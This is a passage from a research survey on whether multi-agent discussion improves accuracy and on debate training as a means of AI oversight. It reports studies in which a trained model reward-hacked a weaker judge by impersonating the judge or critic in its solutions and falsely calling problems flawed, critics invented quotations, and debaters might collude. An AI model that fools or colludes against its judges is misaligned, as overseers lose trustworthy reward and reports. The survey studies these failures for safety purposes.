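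Models fine-tuned on the resulting labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on true labels, on tests that included common misconceptions and checking solutions to GSM8K problems. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for a version of Anthropic's Claude, and it outperformed one trained on human labels. But the search recovers only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the intended labels reflected an arbitrary personal preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because that preference was no more prominent in the model than other coherent ways of dividing the poems.

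## Studies of models that discuss until they agree

In the experiments described so far, training pushed a model's answers towards agreement. Models can also come to agree without any training, by reading one another's answers. Any change in accuracy then comes only from what the models read and the chance to think again. Studies of prompted debate can therefore show whether models conform without becoming more accurate, but not what rewarding agreement would do.

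### The original procedure and its claim

Most of these studies follow Du and colleagues' 2023 procedure, in which copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers, and then revise their own. In most later studies, a majority vote decides the final answer.

Du and colleagues used three copies of the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 arithmetic questions and 100 school word problems from GSM8K.

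| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One agent reviewing its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Vote of three agents | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Discussion among three agents | 81.8 | 85.0 |

The reported margins of error are between 2 and 5 points, so the arithmetic gain over voting is fairly convincing, but the GSM8K gain is not. The comparison also gives discussion an advantage, because each agent writes at least two answers when discussing and only one when voting. But Du and colleagues also found cases in which every agent was wrong at first and the group still reached the correct answer, which a vote on the original answers could not have produced.

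They also noticed early problems. The agents were "relatively 'agreeable'", and when prompts made them trust their own solutions more, they agreed more slowly and reached better final answers. Some groups settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Even so, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents discussion as a way to reach a more accurate consensus.

### Discussion compared with a plain vote

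Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk. They gave five copies of a model seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic and common sense. In one condition they took a vote on the first answers, and in the others the agents discussed the question before voting. The table shows average percentage accuracy over the seven sets when every agent could read all the others' answers.

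| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote, no discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of discussion, then vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of discussion, then vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Groups that discussed usually did better than a single agent, which made discussion look useful. But on average they did worse than groups that only voted, and more rounds of discussion made them worse still. There was some variation across tasks. Qwen's accuracy on common-sense questions was 2 or 3 points higher with discussion, but its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 99% to 76% after two rounds. Most of the question sets had 300 questions or fewer, so the small differences are weak evidence.

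Whether voting or discussion scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen on GSM8K with the method from Du and colleagues' work, voting got 67.0% and discussion 75.3%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting got 94.0% and discussion 88.7%. The older method had marked some correct answers as wrong because it couldn't find them in the text. Discussion may have helped partly by leading agents to state their answers in a form the program could read. This makes the 2023 gains harder to trust, though it doesn't prove they were an artefact, since those experiments used a different model.

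The pattern was similar in a few tests with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, voting scored 94.3% and the best form of discussion scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents on four sets of questions, the scores for voting and discussion never differed by more than 1.6 points.

### Why discussion might not change accuracy

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is then 3/5, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts and then draws an answer, but the overall probability is the same.)

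In each round, the agent reads the answers of the whole group, including its own, and adds 1 to the count of an answer every time it sees it. With five identical agents, all starting at 3 and 2, a round goes as follows:

- Each agent gives the right answer with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five answers are right.
- If exactly three are right, the counts become 6 and 4, and the belief is still 0.6.
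- If all five happen to be right, the counts become 8 and 2, and the belief rises to 0.8.
- If only one is right, the counts become 4 and 6, and the belief falls to 0.4.

The rises and falls cancel on average. In general, if an agent's counts add up to S, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads n answers that are each right with probability p, then

expected new belief = (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

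A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The belief has this property in every round, so its expected value after five rounds is the same as before the discussion. The process closely resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The mixture can drift a long way towards one colour, but neither colour has an advantage beyond its initial share.

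A single agent therefore gains nothing on average from discussion, and any gain for the group comes from the vote. Choi and colleagues also prove, in a result related to Condorcet's theorem, that a vote among enough agents is reliable if the right answer is the most likely one. Their general guarantee needs many voters, more than 100 when there are four options and the right answer leads by 20 percentage points.

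In the example, discussion even makes the majority vote slightly less accurate. The majority of five agents is right 68.3% of the time when they answer independently and 66.7% of the time after one round of discussion. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all five have moved in the same direction, so their errors cancel less often. The chance that two agents give the same answer rises from 52% to 54.4%.

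### What the result assumes

The theorem's most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them, so a right answer with a valid proof has as much influence as a wrong answer with a faulty one. If valid reasoning were even slightly more persuasive, the expected belief in the right answer would rise. The theorem can't establish that arguments have no effect, because it assumes this. Experiments are needed to tell whether it describes real discussions.

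It also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when each agent reads only some of the others or when the agents are different models. Choi and colleagues extend the result to the average belief of a mixed group if everyone reads everyone and each agent's counts add up to the same total. They also assume that all agents answer at the same time. If agents speak in turn, the first speaker could have more influence.

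To test the prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. Accuracy often barely changed. For Qwen, it stayed at about 80% on medical questions and went from 82.3% to 83.4% on common-sense questions, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

The flat lines may also leave out the effect of the first exchange between agents. In the paper's notation, the independent answers belong to round 0, but the published series starts at round 1. In that round, Qwen's agents averaged 54.0% on arithmetic and 77.4% on GSM8K, while the same model working alone averaged 81.4% and 87.1%. If the series follows the notation, most of the drop in accuracy on these two tests came with the first exchange, before the period in which accuracy looks stable.

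Choi and colleagues also tried to steer discussions towards correct answers. In one version, they used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary discussion and 76.9% for voting. This suggests that groups often find correct answers and then lose them. But the result overstates how much better a real discussion could be, because the method also freezes lucky guesses. An agent guessing among four options has an 82% chance of being right at least once in six attempts.

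Without an answer key, they used the majority answer instead. Under one rule, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the other, an agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary discussion, but neither did better than the plain vote on average.

### Cases in which discussion helps

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports large gains after agents discussed logic puzzles. Each character in these puzzles is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents read the characters' statements and try to work out each character's role. They debate one character at a time, and each agent can revise its view before the group moves on. At the end they vote on each character's role separately, and another model breaks any ties.

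| | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group accuracy before discussion | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Group accuracy after discussion | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |
| Average agent before discussion | 35.3% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Average agent after discussion | 77.1% | 55.6% | 44.9% |

The martingale model predicts no change in the last two rows, so it doesn't describe this case. One possible reason is that a wrong role often leads to a contradiction, which another agent can point out. A solution to such a puzzle is also easier to check than to find. On a question about medicine or law, an agent may be able to check a claim only against its own memory.

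But the agents also had several more turns to think about each puzzle, so some or all of the gain could have come from the extra thinking. Wu and colleagues do not report how well the same agents would have done by revising alone.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran that comparison on other questions in *The Cost of Consensus*. Teams of ten identical agents answered each question over three rounds. In one condition, the agents read one another's answers between rounds. In another, called *isolated self-correction*, each agent saw only its own previous answer and received the same instruction to revise it. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school word problems with large and unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult multiple-choice questions.

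For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a single first attempt was right 25.6% of the time, a discussing team 58.8%, and a team of isolated agents 61.0%. The discussing team's improvement over a single attempt is therefore not evidence that discussion helped. The table shows the accuracy and agreement of both kinds of team, in per cent, where agreement is the share of agents that gave the team's most common answer.

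| Model and test | Accuracy, discussion | Accuracy, alone | Agreement, discussion | Agreement, alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 61.0 | 83.5 | 73.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 41.0 | 67.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 81.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
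| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 47.7 | 79.6 | 64.0 |

Discussion was less accurate in every row and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to read what nine others wrote. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. The first row covers 1,017 questions, and the others cover only 100 each. For the first row, the paper instead tests discussion against a third condition, in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Those teams got 63.2%, significantly more than the teams that read reasoning about the problem they were solving.

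These results are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the agents in each discussion were copies of one model with no assigned roles. Larger models might make better use of one another's reasoning. But the comparison shows why even a large rise in accuracy during a discussion doesn't prove that the agents learned anything from each other.

### Agreement without accuracy

For Qwen and Llama, reading other agents' answers raised agreement by 8 to 21 points over working alone, with no gain in accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often an agent adopted the most common answer from the previous round. The rate was highest for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, at 85.5%, and was still 77.2% when each agent saw only two others instead of nine. Following the majority sometimes corrected an error, but the accuracy figures show that, on balance, it didn't help.

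Ministral failed differently on GSM-Hard. Agents with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' responses, yet the agents agreed with each other less than isolated agents did. The extra text seems to have confused the model without drawing it towards the group, so conformity can't explain every case in which discussion lowers accuracy.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also stress how often a team voted for a wrong answer even though at least one agent had given the right one. At least one of ten Llama agents was right on 69.3% of the MMLU-Hard questions, but the team was right on 45.0%. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent can be right by chance. On questions with four options, ten agents guessing at random would include the right answer 94% of the time.

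Mixing models of different ability does not reliably prevent the problem. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) built ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each team's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds. Accuracy fell for all ten teams on common-sense questions, for seven on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and for four on GSM8K. The worst result was on MMLU, where a team of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. But a team with one agent of each kind improved on MMLU, from 57.8% to 63.4%.

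More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it.

Wynn and colleagues then tried to make the agents prioritise correct answers, using a prompt that defined a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other and told each agent to maximise its total. This didn't significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them. The idea came from surveys in which people gave less partisan answers when researchers offered money for correct ones. The agents received no actual reward and their parameters didn't change, so the experiment tests whether a model will follow such an instruction and isn't evidence about training on correct answers.

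The instruction's failure suggests that the agents weren't knowingly giving up accuracy to reach agreement. An agent that can't tell which of two arguments is sound may treat the number of supporters each has as its best evidence. Following the majority is then reasonable for each agent, but it gives the group no new information.

Wu and colleagues measured how well agents resist a majority in their logic puzzles. When an agent began a round in a correct majority, it ended the round with the right answer over 97% of the time. When facing a wrong majority, the stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, ended with the right answer only 34.4% and 30.0% of the time. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams.

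Groups rarely overturned a wrong majority, but in a regression on the puzzles' final accuracy, these reversals had the largest positive weight of any kind of change. The weight was larger for harder puzzles. This is partly because accuracy was measured as the share of roles that the group got right, and overturning a wrong majority usually corrects a role. The result still shows where discussion can improve on a vote, since a vote would have chosen the same answer if the majority was already right.

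Two other results support this conclusion. Groups that started without a clear majority ended up more accurate than those that had one, after controlling for initial accuracy and puzzle size. Agents that followed sound arguments were right over 90% of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. However, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether arguments were sound, and it may have rated an argument more highly because its conclusion was correct.

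### How often groups agree on a wrong answer

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of how often models agree on a wrong answer, and it used more capable models than most of these studies. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B separately answered 4,158 questions from eight fields, each with ten options, and then exchanged reasoning and probabilities three times.

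They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions. On 469 of these, or 23.9%, they ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The rate varied a good deal by field:

| Field | Disputed at first | Ended in wrong consensus | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 388 | 135 | 34.8% |
| Psychology | 126 | 42 | 33.3% |
| Health | 145 | 46 | 31.7% |
| Economics | 135 | 35 | 25.9% |
| Engineering | 312 | 75 | 24.0% |
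| Chemistry | 288 | 55 | 19.1% |
| Physics | 313 | 50 | 16.0% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 31 | 12.1% |

The share was lowest where a model can check an answer by calculation, which fits the large gains on logic puzzles. But it was 35.1% on LogiQA, a separate test of logical reasoning in words, so the share is not low on every test of logic.

These figures don't show that discussion made the models less accurate, because disputed questions are harder than average and at least 69% of them ended in unanimous agreement on the right answer. Unlike Choi and colleagues, who tested smaller models, Wang and colleagues report that discussion followed by a vote was more accurate than a vote alone. They also report that accuracy levelled off after the first exchange. Later exchanges still brought more questions to agreement, so a user who looked only at agreement would have thought the group was still making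 progress.

Unanimity after a discussion is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The models ended up unanimous on 4,020 questions, or 97% of the total, and 586 of those answers were wrong. Of these wrong answers, 117 came from the 2,195 questions on which the models had agreed from the start, an error rate of about 5%. When the models agreed only after a dispute, they were wrong about a quarter of the time. The first, independent answers are therefore worth recording, because the final answers alone don't show which questions were disputed.

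### When different models make the same mistake

The 117 questions also show that separate models don't make independent errors. The three models come from different developers and had not yet seen one another's answers. If each had been wrong on 30% of the questions, independently of the others, with its wrong answers spread evenly over the nine wrong options, all three would have chosen the same wrong option on about one or two of the 4,158 questions.

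Shared difficulty alone can't explain the difference. Even if all three models failed on the same 30% of questions, they would choose the same wrong option only about 15 times if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. On most of the 117 questions, then, all three must have favored the same wrong answer. The models may have learned the same misconception from similar training text, or the question may be easy to misread in a particular way. In some cases the answer key may be wrong, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

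When the three models agreed immediately, their final answer was wrong on 27 of 163 law questions (17%) and 4 of 420 mathematics questions (1%). Condorcet's theorem requires independent voters. Using models from three developers instead of three copies of one model probably makes the voters less dependent on one another, but it doesn't make them independent. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the variety of models was critical to performance in ReConcile, a system where different models hold a round-table discussion and then take a confidence-weighted vote. Wu and colleagues found only modest gains from variety, and none large enough to make up for a team of weak models.

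Discussion can't remove an error that every participant shares, since nobody objects to it. It also doesn't reliably remove an error that only the majority shares, because agents often defer. Training might help with the second problem. Wynn and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers trained some agents to propose answers and others to criticise them, with better results than untrained discussion. MAPoRL, described in the previous section, also rewards agents for correctness. Rewarding agents for agreement instead would encourage the deference that these studies found in models nobody had trained to agree.

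## Experiments that train debaters to convince a judge

Models that discuss a question together often give up correct answers, because nothing rewards them for disagreeing with the majority. In debate training, an agent that concedes loses reward to its opponent.

### The case for opposed rewards

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the original form of this training in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents each choose their own answer to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things.

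The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport, but can settle that point without comparing every possible destination.

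A debate can also reduce a question far too large for the judge to an easy one. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers are below one million, and how many are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong, and Bob identifies such a half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

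Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory to describe how debate could help a judge. A judge with limited ("polynomial") computing time who checks one agent's answer can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes perfect play in many board games. The comparison is inexact because real models don't argue perfectly and human judges make mistakes. In a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, two agents chose which pixels to reveal to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the agents could not lie about a pixel, and nothing prevents debaters from lying in most arguments made in words.

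*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a reason to train debaters by *self-play*, in which a model competes against copies of itself. Under suitable rules, the debater with the right answer has a strategy that gets more reward on average than its opponent, whatever the opponent does. Training for reward should favour that strategy if it can find it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already questioned whether telling the truth is easier than lying when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are much more persuasive than they are.

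### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice defends a false answer against Bob with a 1,000-step argument. One step is wrong, but neither of them can tell which. If Bob has to name the step he disputes, he can only guess, and he will lose 999 debates out of 1,000 even though he knows the argument contains a mistake. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. A dishonest debater can exploit it without understanding its own argument, by breaking an easy question into parts too hard for anyone to check.

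*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the *prover*, still divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim to debate further and has to say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

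In the example, Bob can give every step a probability of 0.999. Whichever step Alice picks is true 999 times in 1,000, which makes his estimate 0.001 too low, and false once in 1,000, which makes it 0.999 too high. These errors average to zero, so Alice can't expect to gain by challenging him in either direction. But his estimates imply that about one of the 1,000 steps is wrong, which is enough to reject an argument that needs all of them.

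Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a false argument, even an obfuscated one. But the same tactic can defeat a true argument. If Alice's proof is correct and needs all 1,000 steps, Bob can still give each step a probability of 0.999 and reject the proof.

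An honest Alice can win only if she can find a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, an argument is stable if it still works when 400 of its 1,000 pieces of evidence turn out to be false. When every efficient argument for a true answer is unstable, the judge will reject the answer, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer error. The theorem also assumes that both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that someone could check with enough access to human judgement. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in the main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrects.

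These results are about which strategies exist, but real training may not find those strategies. None of the training experiments below uses the prover-estimator rules.

### Why the debaters must be real opponents

A debater can be relied on to expose its opponent's errors only if doing so raises its own reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and 0.6 for each debater if the judge declares a draw. Two evenly matched debaters average 0.5 each if they argue to win, but 0.6 each if they collude by calling every answer unclear, which leaves the judge with no help in finding the right answer. Making the two rewards always add up to 1 removes this incentive to collude, because one debater can then gain only if the other loses.

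Fixed-sum rewards do not rule out collusion. A debater that has learned some goal other than winning, as in goal misgeneralisation, might accept a loss in return for something else. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that models that are already misaligned could easily work together to fool the judge. They expect debate training to work because it starts with models that do not yet collude and then rewards them for opposing each other. Debate training is therefore much less useful as a check on models that somebody already distrusts.

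### The first trained debaters

In early experiments, the debaters could read a short story that the judge could not, and the judge had to answer a question about it using only the passages they quoted. Khan and colleagues (2024) strengthened their debaters without training them, by sampling several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. The judge answered more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single *consultant*, a model that argues for one answer with no opponent. The advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive, though the trend was unclear for the strongest models.

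In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to win debates. The model wrote two speeches at each turn, and they trained it to favour the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted to match human verdicts. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during debate training. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

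Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they did at the start. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to a second judge that had played no part in training. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that some consultants had learned the quirks of one particular judge.

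Rebuttals contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, so most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. Because the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, the experiment shows whether better debaters help a judge to choose, but not whether debaters learn to give better answers, which is the question that matters most for training.

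### A critic that keeps the reward honest

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acts as the judge and provides the reward. The group wanted to know whether a critic could stop a model from hacking such a judge.

A single model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles. As "Alice", it solved a competition-style mathematics problem. As "Bob", it read Alice's solution and wrote a short critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The researchers froze the judge, so it never learned from the debates, and they kept the true answers out of training. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and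 Bob's was 0.25. About half of each batch trained the model as Alice and the other half as Bob.

The judge alone could solve only 66.7% of the problems held out for validation. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it supervised. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model to convince the judge without a critic, and trained it directly on the true answers.

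Without a critic, accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers.

In the transcripts, the unopposed model, Alice, fooled the judge by inserting comments into her solutions as if the judge or Bob had written them. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not impersonate anyone late in debate training, though she still took shortcuts in her reasoning.

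Kenton and colleagues care more about the stable accuracy than about the gain of two percentage points. A developer without an answer key couldn't stop training at the peak, so the model's accuracy at the end of a long run is what matters.

The size of the gain is also less certain than the difference in stability. The estimate comes from three runs without a critic and four with debate, and the 45% depends on a single run with true answers. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues say overstates the certainty.

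Slower training might explain part of the stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two-player game under control, and only half of each batch was used to improve Alice's solutions. A model that changes more slowly will take longer to discover tricks. However, accuracy under debate had levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, and when the researchers matched Alices and Bobs from different stages of the run, neither role was clearly improving after that point. This makes it less likely that the run was just too short for debate to fail. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would test this more directly.

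Two other attempts to protect the judge made things worse. When the judge saw two solutions and had to pick the better one, the model hacked it sooner. When Alice had to set out her work in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster.

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. The model trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but the models trained to please the judge lost much less of their reward. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge on one problem usually fools it on others, while each problem may need different mathematics. The habit of fooling the judge might therefore spread even if the judge is exploitable on only a small share of the training problems.

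### A weaker judge and misaligned prompts

In the main experiment, the judge could often work out the answer without the debate. To make it rely more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model hacked this weaker judge even faster. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and a third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob, slowed it further. With all three turns, accuracy came close to that of the full judge with two. The third turn had made no difference with the full judge, whose verdicts had stayed reliable without it.

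The debates were less impressive than the scores. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice used capital letters in her replies and accused Bob of various failings. The extra turn still helped, apparently because the exchange drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But correct solutions were easier to defend, and training gradually taught her to ignore the instruction. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as with ordinary prompts. This also happened without a critic, so it has more to do with the judge's reward than with debate. As before, debate raised the peak accuracy and made the judge harder to fool.

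They also told Bob to lead the weaker judge to the wrong verdict. Bob kept making up errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy still reached roughly the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to pursue a bad goal during earlier training might not give it up so easily.

### When the critic hacks the judge

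Debate training worked in these experiments only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer, their length impressed the judge, and Bob won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads by default to some form of judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

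Telling Bob to be honest didn't help. The standard prompt instructed him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he earned more reward when Alice lost, so by the end he rarely conceded. He found some real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

The judge seems to be part of the difficulty. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Bob alone on the true answers, and he learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or that its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

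Kenton and colleagues compare their results with an experiment that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran at about the same time, which also used math problems and had a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, but the judge got worse because the critic learned to attack every solution harshly and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

A proposer can learn from a judge that is usually wrong, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then right 84% of the time. After the critic learns to pressure the judge into rejecting solutions, the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, so its verdicts are right 43% of the time. But a correct solution is still more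 likely to win than a wrong one, by 25 percentage points instead of 50. Training therefore still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions, though more weakly. The push would disappear if the critic could get every solution rejected.

Several differences in design might explain why one judge held up and the other didn't:

- Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems, and their starting model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why they handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.
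- The DeepMind model was more capable and worked on problems it could not yet solve reliably, so Alice and Bob both had more to gain from learning mathematics.
- The DeepMind critics had to keep their visible critiques to 150 words or fewer, though they could reason privately at greater length.

The word limit may be the most important of these, because the DeepMind critics also overwhelmed the judge when they had no limit. If so, the two experiments agree more than their main results suggest. Both show that opposed rewards can improve answers and that a critic will exploit the judge if it can.

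### Does the critic need training?

Training a critic is expensive and creates a second model that might exploit the judge. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether an ordinary, untrained critic would be enough, using best-of-n selection in place of training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could strengthen the proposer by choosing among more solutions, or strengthen the critic by giving more weight to the critiques that lowered the judge's estimate the most.

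The two kinds of critic can favour different solutions. Suppose one solution scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 against three critiques, and another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, so it wins against an ordinary critic. If the critic always finds the most damaging argument, only each solution's lowest score counts, and the second wins by 0.5 to 0.1.

When the researchers selected solutions using the judge alone, stronger selection lowered accuracy on a set of programming problems, a small-scale case of overoptimisation. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Strengthening the critic made no measurable difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs, but the main experiments used only 28 questions, so small benefits would have been hard to detect. Letting the proposer reply helped on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs,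 where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

This appears to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must be trained along with the proposer. One explanation is that reinforcement learning lets the proposer discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and gives it time to learn the weaknesses of a particular critic. Best-of-n allows neither because it treats each question separately.

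Another explanation is that the ordinary critic in the best-of-n experiment had many attempts. A follow-up analysis of the same data found that averaging the judge's scores over more critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little in most settings. In the DeepMind training runs, the judge saw only one critique of each solution. A frozen critic might have done better there if the researchers had averaged the judge's scores over several critiques.

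One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows that a critique can persuade a judge of the right verdict with a wrong calculation. The problem asks how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposed formula was incorrect. A weak critique didn't identify a case where the formula failed, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used a network with three points in a row and the walker starting in the middle. According to this critique, the formula gave 6 and the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. But the true answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average.

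In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at how judges use a critique, without training any models. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of it acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and a weaker model judged the answer. They compared this with a version without the critic, in which the first model defended its own answer. The table shows how many percentage points the critic added to the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. It also shows how often the judge checked the answer itself when its verdict was right.

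| Stronger model and judge | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
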